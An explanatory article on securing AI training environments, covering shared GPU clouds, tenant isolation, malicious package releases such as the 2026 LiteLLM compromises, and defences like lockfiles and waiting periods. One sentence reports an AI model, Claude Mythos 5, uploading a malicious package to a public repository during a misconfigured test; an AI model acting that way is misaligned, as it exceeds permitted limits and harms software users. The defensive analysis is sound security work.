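# Security of AI Development Environments: Software Dependencies, Machine Images and Shared Training Platforms

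## What is shared when a model is trained on rented machines?

A training environment is everything people use to build, train and test an AI model: the machines, the software, the storage, and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that give access to them. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers step by step on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most teams own very little of their training environment. They install software written by strangers and run it on a cloud company's servers. A platform that runs several customers' work on the same infrastructure is called multi-tenant, and each customer is a tenant.

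When a model is trained on rented machines, malicious code can arrive with the software, and the barriers between tenants can fail. How much harm either problem causes depends on what the attacker and the victim share, so it helps to first separate the environment into its parts.

### The layers

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, disks and devices, so anyone who controls the kernel controls the machine.

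| Layer | What it is | Who usually writes or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The script that defines the model and repeats the training step | The team |
| Packages | Ready-made libraries such as PyTorch, plus whatever those libraries need | Companies and volunteers the team has never met |
| Container | A packaged program that runs apart from others but uses the host's kernel | The team, usually on top of someone else's base |
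| Machine image | A copy of a disk with operating system, drivers and libraries, from which a server starts | The platform or a vendor |
| GPU driver | The software through which programs reach the GPU | The chip maker, most often NVIDIA |
| Host | The physical server, commonly with eight GPUs | The platform |
| Fabric | The fast internal network that joins the GPUs of a cluster | The platform |
| Storage | Networked disks for training data and saved models | The platform |
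| Control plane | Management software that starts jobs, assigns machines and holds credentials | The platform, often with open-source parts |

The control plane comes last in the table, but it reaches into nearly every layer above it.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a team rents a few servers to train an existing 70-billion-parameter model a little further. It first installs the libraries it needs, using an installer that downloads each package, and any other packages it relies on, from a package registry (a public store such as PyPI for Python). All of these packages are dependencies. Their code runs with the same rights as the team's own, so a compromised package can read whatever the training script can read. Other teams around the world install the same files from the same registry.

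Next the team packs code and libraries into a container and submits the job. The platform's control plane then picks hosts and gives the job the credentials it needs to reach its data. Some platforms run a single control plane for all their tenants. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists this among the bad designs found in audits of GPU clouds.

The hosts start from a machine image and launch the container. A container needs extra software to reach a GPU. On NVIDIA hardware, this is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs with administrator rights on the host. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz, looked for flaws in the toolkit because GPUs were the one thing all AI providers had in common. If the platform has split the host among several tenants, the other tenants' programs are running next to the team's by this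 point.

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, describe three networks in a cluster of H100s, then NVIDIA's standard training GPU. A front-end network carries internet traffic, scheduling messages and storage traffic, typically at 200 to 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) per server. A second network, the fabric, carries the results that GPUs exchange during training, at 3,200 Gbit/s per server in the usual design. A slow management network lets the operator reinstall a server or check its fans. Other tenants' traffic may cross the same switches on all three networks.

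Finally, the job saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume after a crash. Crashes are routine in large runs, where the GPUs work in lockstep and one failed part stalls them all. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. The benchmark consortium MLCommons suggests saving roughly 20 checkpoints between expected failures, which for a cluster of that size means one every 9.3 minutes. NVIDIA says checkpoints are commonly saved every 15 to 30 minutes. Even at that rate, the job writes the project's most valuable file to the platform's storage dozens of times a day.

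Two tenants can share a machine even if they never use it at the same time. When the first tenant's job ends, the host goes back into the pool and somebody else rents it. Anything the first tenant left in memory, on disk or in the firmware is still there unless the platform has cleared it.

### Four degrees of separation

How close one tenant can get to another depends on how the platform separates them. Four arrangements are common, and platforms often combine them, for instance by running containers inside virtual machines.

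Customers are in closest contact when they share a process, a single running program that works for several of them. The training service Tinker operates this way. Its customers train LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a large model, and leave the large model itself unchanged. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes each pool of machines as "a single large training run that is time-shared" between adapters, often from different users. The risk is reduced because customers have no ordinary way to run code inside the pool. Their training loops run on their own computers and send the service only data and requests. But the separation between customers then depends entirely on the service's program making no mistakes, and some of the data is sensitive. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists the investment firm Bridgewater, which trained a model to filter financial documents, and Lightning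 Rod Labs, which trained one on patient notes.

In a container, each tenant runs its own code and sees only its own files and processes, but all containers on a host share one kernel. A flaw in that kernel, or in a privileged helper such as NVIDIA's toolkit, can give an attacker control of the host and everything on it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), a bulletin on three flaws in the software that launches containers, that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to keep customers apart.

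A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called the hypervisor divides the real hardware among several of them. An attacker who rents a virtual machine and takes over its kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the others. Virtual machines therefore isolate customers much better than containers do, but they can still leak some information because they share physical chips and can affect one another's timing. Nanos and colleagues rate relying on virtual machines alone to separate customers on shared hardware as less serious than relying on containers alone, "but still risky".

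Bare metal means renting the whole physical server, usually with full administrator rights. No other customer's workloads run on that server, but the network fabric, storage and control plane may still serve other customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, the labs that train the most advanced models rent bare metal and generally give the cloud operator read-only access to their systems.

### Why platforms share, and who runs them

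Giving every customer a bare-metal server would be safer but would waste a lot of expensive hardware. Patel and Nishball priced a server with eight H100s at $256,000 to $270,000 in 2024. Haranas and Martin (2026), in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*, quote an industry example of renting 1,000 newer B300 chips at $5 per chip per hour, which works out to about $44 million a year.

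Customers use only part of the computing capacity they pay for. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that average compute use on a university cluster of 219 GPUs was 19.8% over one week, while jobs queued because research groups had hit their fixed quotas. The cluster used older chips, and one week at one site is limited evidence, but the production studies the paper cites found only 25% to 52%. At those rates, between $21 million and $33 million of the $44 million a year goes on idle capacity. Nobody could recover all of it, since a GPU that is idle for only a few milliseconds while it waits for data is hard to lend to another job. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) argues that better scheduling and GPU sharing could recover much of it while preserving "performance isolation", which means that one job does not slow another down. Performance isolation does not guarantee that jobs cannot read each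 other's memory.

Small users pay proportionally the most to avoid sharing a server. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) examined serverless platforms, where customers upload short programs and the provider runs them wherever it has room. The cheapest dedicated servers from Amazon and Microsoft, at $323 and $444 a month, cost more than ten times as much as the same work on the shared service. A training run that keeps eight GPUs busy around the clock avoids this extra cost because it leaves no room on the host for other customers anyway. Host sharing therefore mostly affects tests, notebooks and small training jobs, while large runs share the network and storage with other customers.

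The companies that rent out GPUs fall into two groups. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for which GPUs are one product among many. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon still in the lead. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. The research firm Gartner forecasts that they will hold 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, according to *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026). They already have very large customers. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to its competitor Lambda in 2026.

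The main security difference between hyperscalers and neoclouds is experience. Hyperscalers have been renting out parts of servers to customers who don't trust one another since the 2000s. Patel and Nishball counted a couple of dozen small neoclouds in 2024 that were relatively new to running data centres at all. To save money, they advised these firms to leave out the programmable network cards that other providers use to separate tenants' networks, because bare-metal customers would not need them. This is a sensible way to cut costs, but the provider then has to separate the networks somewhere else.

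### What an attacker wants, and how big it is

The most obvious target is the weights, since a thief who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. Training data may be worth as much, particularly if it holds medical or financial records. Computing time can be resold, and at $5 per GPU-hour, one hijacked eight-GPU server is worth $960 a day. An attacker may also want to alter the model, for example by adding a hidden behaviour, which requires write access rather than read access and may involve changing only a few files. Credentials are also a target because they can give an attacker access to the weights, data, computing time and model files.

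These things differ enormously in size. The table assumes a model with 70 billion parameters and a steady outbound connection of 10 Gbit/s, which is a small fraction of the capacity of one server's front-end link.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 2 bytes per parameter | 140 GB | 112 seconds |
| Full training checkpoint, at 14 bytes per parameter | 980 GB | About 13 minutes |
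| A credential that opens the storage | A few hundred bytes | Under a microsecond |

A checkpoint is much bigger than the weights because it also holds the optimizer state, the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. The optimizer state takes up 12 of the checkpoint's 14 bytes per parameter. Published sizes vary with what the software saves and how people count gigabytes. MLCommons gives 912 GB for a model of this size, which matches 980 GB if its gigabytes are binary (1,073,741,824 bytes each). NVIDIA gives 782 GB, also in binary units, for a checkpoint with 12 bytes per parameter.

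A thief who wants only a working copy of the model doesn't need the optimizer state and can copy the weights in two minutes. Throttling the outbound connection to 1 Gbit/s raises that to 19 minutes, and the checkpoint takes more than two hours, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Throttling doesn't prevent theft of the credential, which fits in a single network packet. If the storage accepts that credential from elsewhere, the attacker can fetch the large files later without using the training machine's connection.

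Data volume is also a poor way to detect an extra copy inside the data centre. A job that saves 980 GB every 15 to 30 minutes writes 47 to 94 terabytes a day, and one extra copy adds only 1% or 2% to that. The same copy should be much easier to notice when it leaves the platform for the internet.

### Three kinds of trust

A team that trains on rented machines trusts three different parties, and a defence against one of them often does nothing about the others.

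A team training a model trusts the people who wrote the code it installs. It has to do so even on its own machines, because a malicious package runs just as well there as on rented ones.

A model trained on rented machines may share a physical server with other customers' machines, so its security depends on the isolation between them. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, were the first to show that an attacker needs little luck to land on the same server as a particular victim, even in a huge cloud. On EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, they launched machines of every type in every zone and found that the internal network addresses revealed both type and zone. They could then use a victim's address to choose which machines to rent. EC2 also tended to put machines that started at about the same time on the same servers, so they waited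 for a victim to start and then launched 20 machines of the same type in the same zone.

To check whether two machines shared a server, the researchers compared the first network stop outside each machine, which was the same for all machines on one server. They verified this test with a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs pass data through a physical side effect. One machine read heavily from a shared disk while the other timed its own reads, and 60 of 62 five-bit messages arrived intact. Using machines that cost ten cents an hour each, the attacker reached the chosen victim's server in 12 of 30 trials, or 40%.

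The victims in those trials were the researchers' own accounts, although the method also worked twice against a commercial company's demonstration server. The researchers could then learn only coarse information about a neighbour, such as how busy it was. The largest machine types seemed to have servers to themselves and never turned up beside one another, which is reassuring for anyone whose job fills a whole server. The 40% figure is for Amazon's service in 2008, but the underlying problem has lasted. In 2025, Shao and colleagues got programs from different accounts onto the same server in Microsoft's Azure Functions.

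Ristenpart and colleagues assumed throughout that the provider was honest and its management software sound. This is the third trust, in the platform's owner, who can normally read the storage, replace the machine image and inspect a running host. An honest owner can still be careless, and a mistake in the control plane can expose tenants whose own machines are properly secured.

The three can also fail in sequence. If an honest neighbour installs a compromised package, the package's author gains a foothold on the shared host without having to open an account or work out where the victim is.

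## How does a compromised package reach a training environment?

Most packages on a training machine were installed because somebody typed the package's name or because another package required it. Nobody reads the code at that point. An installer, such as pip (the standard one for Python) or uv (a popular newer one), makes a series of automatic choices, and an attacker can exploit nearly all of them.

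### What an installer does

Suppose a team wants to use LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. The team might use it to generate synthetic training data or to have one model grade another's answers. If the team's requirements file contains only the library's name, the installer downloads the newest version listed in the registry. If the file gives a range, such as "1.80 or later", the installer downloads the newest version in that range. In both cases, two installations an hour apart can produce different code even if the team has changed nothing.

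The installer then reads the chosen version's own list of requirements, picks a version of each, and repeats this for each of those packages until it has the whole tree. The packages further down the tree are called transitive dependencies. A team can fix the exact version of every package it names and still receive a new release of one it doesn't know it uses, unless a lockfile covers the whole tree.

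By default, pip installs packages from PyPI, but companies often run a private registry for internal packages, and PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has its own for test builds. When a user adds a second registry, pip searches both and takes the best-matching version from either, even if a package with that name was supposed to come from only one of them.

Whether installing a package runs its code depends on the type of file. A wheel is a ready-built archive, which the installer unpacks into a folder called site-packages without running any of the package's code. A source distribution needs building first, so the installer runs the package's build script with the rights of whoever started the installation. Libraries that compile their own GPU code often come as source distributions. Unpacking wheels has also carried a risk, because they are ZIP files and programs can read the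 same ZIP file differently. A scanner could have inspected one set of files while the installer unpacked another. PyPI now rejects archives that exploit these differences, after the discovery that uv extracted some archives differently from other installers. It found no evidence that anyone had used the technique on PyPI.

Once a package is in site-packages, its code normally runs only when a program imports it. But Python also reads every file ending in .pth in that folder each time it starts. These files are mainly used to list extra folders for Python to search, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the only way to prevent this is to start Python with a special option. A malicious .pth file therefore runs in every Python program that uses the same installation, including a training script that never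 imports the package. A file named sitecustomize.py has much the same effect.

### Names that lead to the wrong package

The best-known case of confusion between two registries involved PyTorch's test builds. In December 2022, these builds depended on torchtriton, a package that existed only on PyTorch's own registry. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious version. From December 25 to December 30, anyone who used pip to install the Linux test build got the PyPI version. Its malicious code ran when a program imported the triton library. The code collected environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to remote machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them out disguised as DNS lookups, which many firewalls let through.

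The attacker exploited the assumption that a package name belongs to whoever used it first, and did not break into PyTorch itself. In fact, each registry keeps its own list of names. Alex Birsan had shown in *Dependency Confusion* (2021) that the same method worked against more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. In response, the project renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

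Attackers who don't know any internal package names can register a name close to that of a popular package and wait for people to mistype the original. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that about 700 to 800 new projects are created each day, and that most malware arrives as new packages that either have look-alike names or rely on persuading people to install them. The uploader can also be an AI model. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

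Attackers can also exploit package names that coding models invent. A model asked to write a program will sometimes import a package that doesn't exist, and anyone can then register that name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often this happens by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checking every package name against the registries. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

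An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model common programming questions, note which invented names recur, and register them.

The models in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and coding ability has improved so much since then that the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Coding agents, unlike the models in the test, also install packages and see an error when a name doesn't exist, which helps until an attacker registers the name and the installation succeeds. A wrong name can also stay in use after the model that produced it has been replaced. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security found that models kept recommending a package called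 huggingface-cli, which didn't exist (the real tool of that name comes inside another package). Lanyado registered an empty package under the name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong name into the installation instructions for one of its research repositories.

### Poisoned releases of genuine packages

An attacker who controls a real package can publish a malicious release under its correct name, so careful spelling doesn't protect users, even when they install from the right registry. PyPI treats this as a separate class of malware, "injected" into projects that many people already use.

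In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a popular library for training image-recognition models. Like most projects, it had a build pipeline on GitHub that ran automatically when outsiders proposed changes. The attacker submitted proposals from branches whose names contained shell commands, and the pipeline ran those commands because it inserted the branch name into a command of its own. This let the attacker plant files in a cache that the release job also used, and the pipeline published version 8.3.41 with a cryptocurrency miner inside. The maintainers released 8.3.42 as a replacement, but the same compromised pipeline built it, so it also contained the miner. Days later, the attacker used a stolen publishing token to release two more malicious versions.

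Anyone who had read the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong with it. The attack worked because the pipeline could run text chosen by a stranger as commands. The miner was a fairly mild payload, since miners steal computing time and tend to be noticed because they use so much of it. The attacks of 2026 targeted credentials, which attackers can use to reach the next victim.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

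Trivy is a security scanner that developers use to find known vulnerabilities in their software. At 17:43 UTC on March 19, 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP used a stolen service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub plug-in to malicious code. Every project that ran the tampered scanner risked exposing any credentials the scanner could access.

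In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses in their own build pipeline at LiteLLM. Every step shared one environment, that environment permanently held the publishing passwords, and the pipeline always installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner. Boost Security counted more than 230 stored values that the scanning job could access. Some were ordinary settings such as region names, but others were credentials the scanner did not need, including passwords for PyPI and Docker Hub (a public store of containers), keys for three large clouds, and keys for dozens of AI providers.

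This explanation is probably right, since PyPI and LiteLLM both blame Trivy and TeamPCP put its name to both attacks. But nobody has confirmed every step. Boost Security checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from March 19 to March 24 and found the clean Trivy 0.69.3 in all of them. The tampered version may have run in a job outside the sample or on a developer's own computer.

With the stolen credentials the group uploaded two versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the build pipeline. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24. Its malicious code sat in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only if a program imported that part. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 with a .pth file added, and from then on, as Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, pointed out, installation alone was enough. (PyPI's summary has the malware running "on install".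 Strictly, it ran the next time Python started.)

The malware searched the disk and the environment for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested new cloud tokens and tried to read AWS's password store, according to the official advisory that Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. The malware then installed itself as a background service named "System Telemetry Service". If it found Kubernetes, the open-source software that many platforms use as their control plane, it also started a new container. It sent everything it collected to a domain that closely resembled LiteLLM's.

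A bug in the malware led to its discovery. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of 1.82.8, a code editor on a laptop at the AI company FutureSearch launched a small helper tool. The tool listed LiteLLM as a requirement without specifying a version, so the installer fetched the newest one. The .pth file started a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. By 11:09 there were about 11,000 processes, and the owner had to force a reboot. FutureSearch (2026) published the record of the investigation, which began as an attempt to find out why the laptop had frozen. If the malware's author had tested it properly, the laptop would have worked normally and the theft would have continued for longer.

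At 11:48 a researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. By then TeamPCP controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, and at 12:49 it used the account to close the warning without comment. Boost Security later reviewed the 334 comments on the warning and found that 293 were filler, such as "Thanks, that helped!", from 123 accounts, most of which looked like they belonged to real developers. At least 72% of those accounts had also flooded a discussion of the Trivy attack, so TeamPCP had probably stolen them. Just before 13:00 the group began making 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories public, which took a little over three minutes. Several contained the production configurations of LiteLLM's business customers.

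Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available, which matters to anyone checking old build logs. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the period as "about 40 minutes" from 10:39. PyPI gives it as 2 hours 32 minutes, from the upload until it quarantined the package, which stops installers from fetching it. By PyPI's account, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine came another 1 hour 12 minutes later.

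PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the right one. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, and if LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes were correct, it would have done so before anyone had reported a problem. The download numbers also fit only the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which is about 780 a minute over 2 hours 32 minutes. Over 40 minutes it would be nearly 3,000 a minute, when users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. In its notice, LiteLLM tells everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and that is the safer window to use.

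Those 780 downloads a minute were a little under half of the usual traffic. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. The downloads show how quickly a bad release spreads without anybody choosing to upgrade, though there may be fewer victims than downloads because one automated system can fetch a package hundreds of times.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

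LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. It separated the steps from one another, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. The second attack came through a system outside that pipeline.

On May 27, someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key, which kept working for another 136 days.

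The agent tool had a GitHub token so that it could propose code changes. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and that nobody had limited its permissions. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so sensitive changes required no further authentication. On October 10 an attacker used the old master key to enter the tool and took the token. That evening the attacker used jobs on temporary branches to extract two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs minutes later.

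Eleven days later, the attacker moved on to a release. The attacker first planned to get a change into the release system through the normal process, using one stolen identity to propose it and another to approve it, but the repository's approval rules were strict enough to block this. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the rules, and redirected the release system to a look-alike repository whose address differed from the real one by one hyphen.

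As another safeguard, a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office normally has to approve each release. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release together. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang concede that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule even if the company hadn't relaxed it.

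The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times for October 21, which can be compared with March.

| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious upload to PyPI (UTC) | 10:39 | 11:39–11:40 |
| From upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | About 26 min |
| From first report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 17 min |
| Total time available on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | About 1 h 43 min |
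| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

Outsiders spotted the second attack three times as fast, but removing the package took just as long. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, which was 5:06 a.m. in California, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people with access to them. The official container image had been safe in March because its build used fixed versions, but in October the attacker replaced the image as well.

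LiteLLM 1.107.0 put three files into site-packages. The first was a 12-byte .pth file that only imported the second, a credential stealer. The third, sitecustomize.py, ran the stealer again every hour and fetched more code from the attacker. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release with the public source code and found none of the three files there. The only trace in the source archive on PyPI was an extra line in a packaging file, which made the build tool include another folder.

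The stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the AI-provider keys in any LiteLLM database it could reach. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon credentials. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

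The two attacks breached different security boundaries. In March, a tool that didn't need the publishing passwords could read them, and the attacker published the new versions outside the pipeline. A user who compared PyPI with GitHub could have noticed that these versions had no matching GitHub release. In October, LiteLLM (2026) found that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The pipeline's later steps, including signing, worked as designed because the attacker had gained the authority to give it instructions.

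### Why training machines are rich targets

LiteLLM is usually used alongside a training job, in the code that generates data or tests the result. PyTorch Lightning runs the training loop itself, which feeds data to the model, adjusts the weights and saves checkpoints. On April 30, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which stole credentials when a program imported the library. Any script that uses Lightning has to import it, and does so on the machines that hold the GPUs, the data and the checkpoints. Less than two weeks later, another campaign compromised more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official library for calling Mistral's models.

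Trend Micro assessed that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM because it was spreading through developers' tools. But the same malware collects far more from a training machine than from an ordinary laptop.

Cloud credentials are the main reason. A training job has to read its dataset, write its checkpoints and often start or replace machines, so teams tend to give it broad rights over storage and computing. Malware can obtain the job's credentials even if they aren't stored on the disk. On the large clouds, nearly any program running on a rented machine can, by default, request temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata server. The March malware made this request. If the job's rights cover a whole storage area, the thief can read every project in it, including models that were never on the infected machine.

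Training environments also reinstall their software often. If a compromised package is available for 2 hours 32 minutes, a container rebuilt once a day at a random hour has about an 11% chance of being rebuilt during that window. A system that reinstalls its packages every hour will do so at least twice in that time. Some teams install packages each time a job starts, and large jobs crash and restart often. Each restart can install the newest version on the registry, quite possibly overnight and on several hundred machines at once.

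Deleting a compromised package may not remove the attacker's code. In March, the background service and the extra Kubernetes container were both outside LiteLLM's folder, so a team that replaced version 1.82.8 with a clean one could still have had the attacker's code running on its cluster.

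## Which defences against compromised packages work, and where do they fail?

A training team directly controls the defences available to whoever installs a package, but not those that are up to the people who publish it.

### Fixing the exact files

A lockfile lists every package in the dependency tree with its exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it differs from the one listed. PyPI warns that the popular command "pip freeze" doesn't produce a lockfile in this sense, because it records only names and versions.

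A lockfile written on March 23, 2026 would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. One written at 11:00 UTC the next day would have recorded the malware's hash, and every machine using it would have installed the malware without an error. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that the malicious files were real PyPI uploads with valid hashes. A hash check guarantees only that a file hasn't changed since the team chose it, so it can't detect a file that was already malicious.

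Build tools need hash checks too. LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded Trivy without checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Version tags on GitHub don't replace this check, because anyone who controls the repository can point them to different commits, as TeamPCP did. PyPI therefore recommends specifying the exact commit, whose identifier is a hash.

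GPU libraries are among the hardest to lock. The same version of PyTorch comes in several builds for different versions of NVIDIA's software, each with its own hash, so a lockfile made on a laptop may not work on the cluster. When a library compiles its GPU code during installation, the hash covers only the source archive, not any further files the build script may download. A team can avoid this by compiling the library once, storing the result and locking that file.

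A lockfile also preserves any security flaws in the versions it locks. After the March attack, Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* used LiteLLM 1.82.6, then the last clean version, as its example of what to lock. Locking it protected teams from TeamPCP's attack, but LiteLLM later disclosed that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how its proxy server checks keys. If a team stayed on 1.82.6, the flaw could let anyone who could reach its proxy server inject commands into the database.

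### Waiting before accepting a new version

Teams have to update, and a waiting period makes updates less risky. The installer ignores any file uploaded to the registry in, say, the last three days and picks the newest version older than that. The installer uv has a setting for this, and pip has accepted a cut-off date since version 26.0.

The October release of LiteLLM was available on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, or 103 minutes. A system that rebuilds once a day at a random time, without a lockfile, had a 7% chance of installing it (103/1,440 minutes). For an organisation with 40 such systems, the chance that at least one installed it was 95% (1 − (1 − 0.0715)^40). Both chances would have been zero if the systems had waited 24 hours before installing new releases.

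The same arithmetic works for other attacks. Telnyx, a library for a phone and messaging service, was another victim of the March campaign.

| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | One daily rebuild | Forty daily rebuilds | With a 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 103 min | 7% | 95% | 0% |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 152 min | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 222 min | 15% | Over 99% | 0% |
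| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | 100% | 100% | Still exposed for about 4 days |

The figures for forty systems assume that they rebuild at unrelated times. If one nightly schedule rebuilds them all at once, there is a 7% chance that all forty get infected, and otherwise none do.

The torchtriton case shows that a one-day delay before installing new releases can be too short. The three-day delay PyPI gives as an example would have left users exposed for about two days, while the seven days that the *Python Developer Tooling Handbook* suggests for company mirrors would have covered the whole attack.

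Waiting a week before installing a new release only helps if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. In March, a victim whose laptop had frozen found it. If everyone waited, there would be fewer early victims to notice malware, but security companies would still inspect new releases, which they can do without using them in their own software. A researcher at one of these companies reported the October release within 26 minutes. However, malware that stays inactive for ten days might well get past both the researchers and the week's wait.

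The larger drawback of waiting to install new releases is that it delays security fixes. In May 2026, LiteLLM counted 89 vulnerabilities that it had patched in four weeks. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that AI agents have made this delay more dangerous, since an agent can read a public patch and work out how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it. A rule that holds back every update for a week leaves users exposed to such attacks for that week.

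The sensible compromise is to delay installing new releases but make exceptions for urgent security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, and PyPI shows how to override it by hand for one named version. Someone still has to decide which fixes are urgent. A fix for an internet-facing proxy server probably is, while one for a plotting library on a closed cluster can usually wait.

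### Putting a proxy in front of the registry

A waiting period set separately on each machine does not protect a machine that somebody forgot to configure. A company can instead run a package proxy, also called a private mirror, a server that fetches packages from the public registry, stores them and supplies them to every installer in the company. Rules set on the proxy then apply to all of the company's machines.

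A proxy also solves the problem behind the torchtriton compromise. Installers fetch all packages from one address, and the proxy can reserve internal names so that packages with those names never come from outside. It can also refuse unapproved packages, which is the best defence against look-alike and invented names. A waiting period is less effective against these names because a package can go unnoticed for months, as the empty huggingface-cli package did.

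Reviewing packages before approving them takes work, and coding agents are adding to it. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports measurements by the company Bloom Security showing that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350, or about 16 per working day, on some developers' machines. Many will be packages the company already knows, but a reviewer who gets two or three unfamiliar names a day from each developer will soon start approving them without checking them.

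The proxy is also a new shared component that every job relies on. Anyone who takes it over can send malicious code to the whole cluster. Lockfiles limit this danger because an altered file won't match its hash, but only if the team didn't get the hashes through the compromised proxy. A flaw in the proxy can also give an otherwise isolated job a connection to the outside, since the job may still be able to reach the proxy.

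PyPI's quarantine doesn't affect copies already stored elsewhere. A proxy that had fetched the October release at noon could have kept serving it until an administrator deleted it.

### Scanning, and why comparison with the source is hard

Scanners look for suspicious code in a package, run the package in a sandbox (a closed test environment) or compare it with its public source. Comparing it with the source looks promising for LiteLLM, because the source on GitHub was clean in both attacks.

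Singh made that comparison for the October release and found that the version label on GitHub pointed to a commit whose settings file gave the version as 1.108.0. The package matched a later commit, apart from the attacker's folder and five edited files. Four of those edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. A scanner that required an exact match would also have flagged clean LiteLLM releases, and people learn to ignore false alarms.

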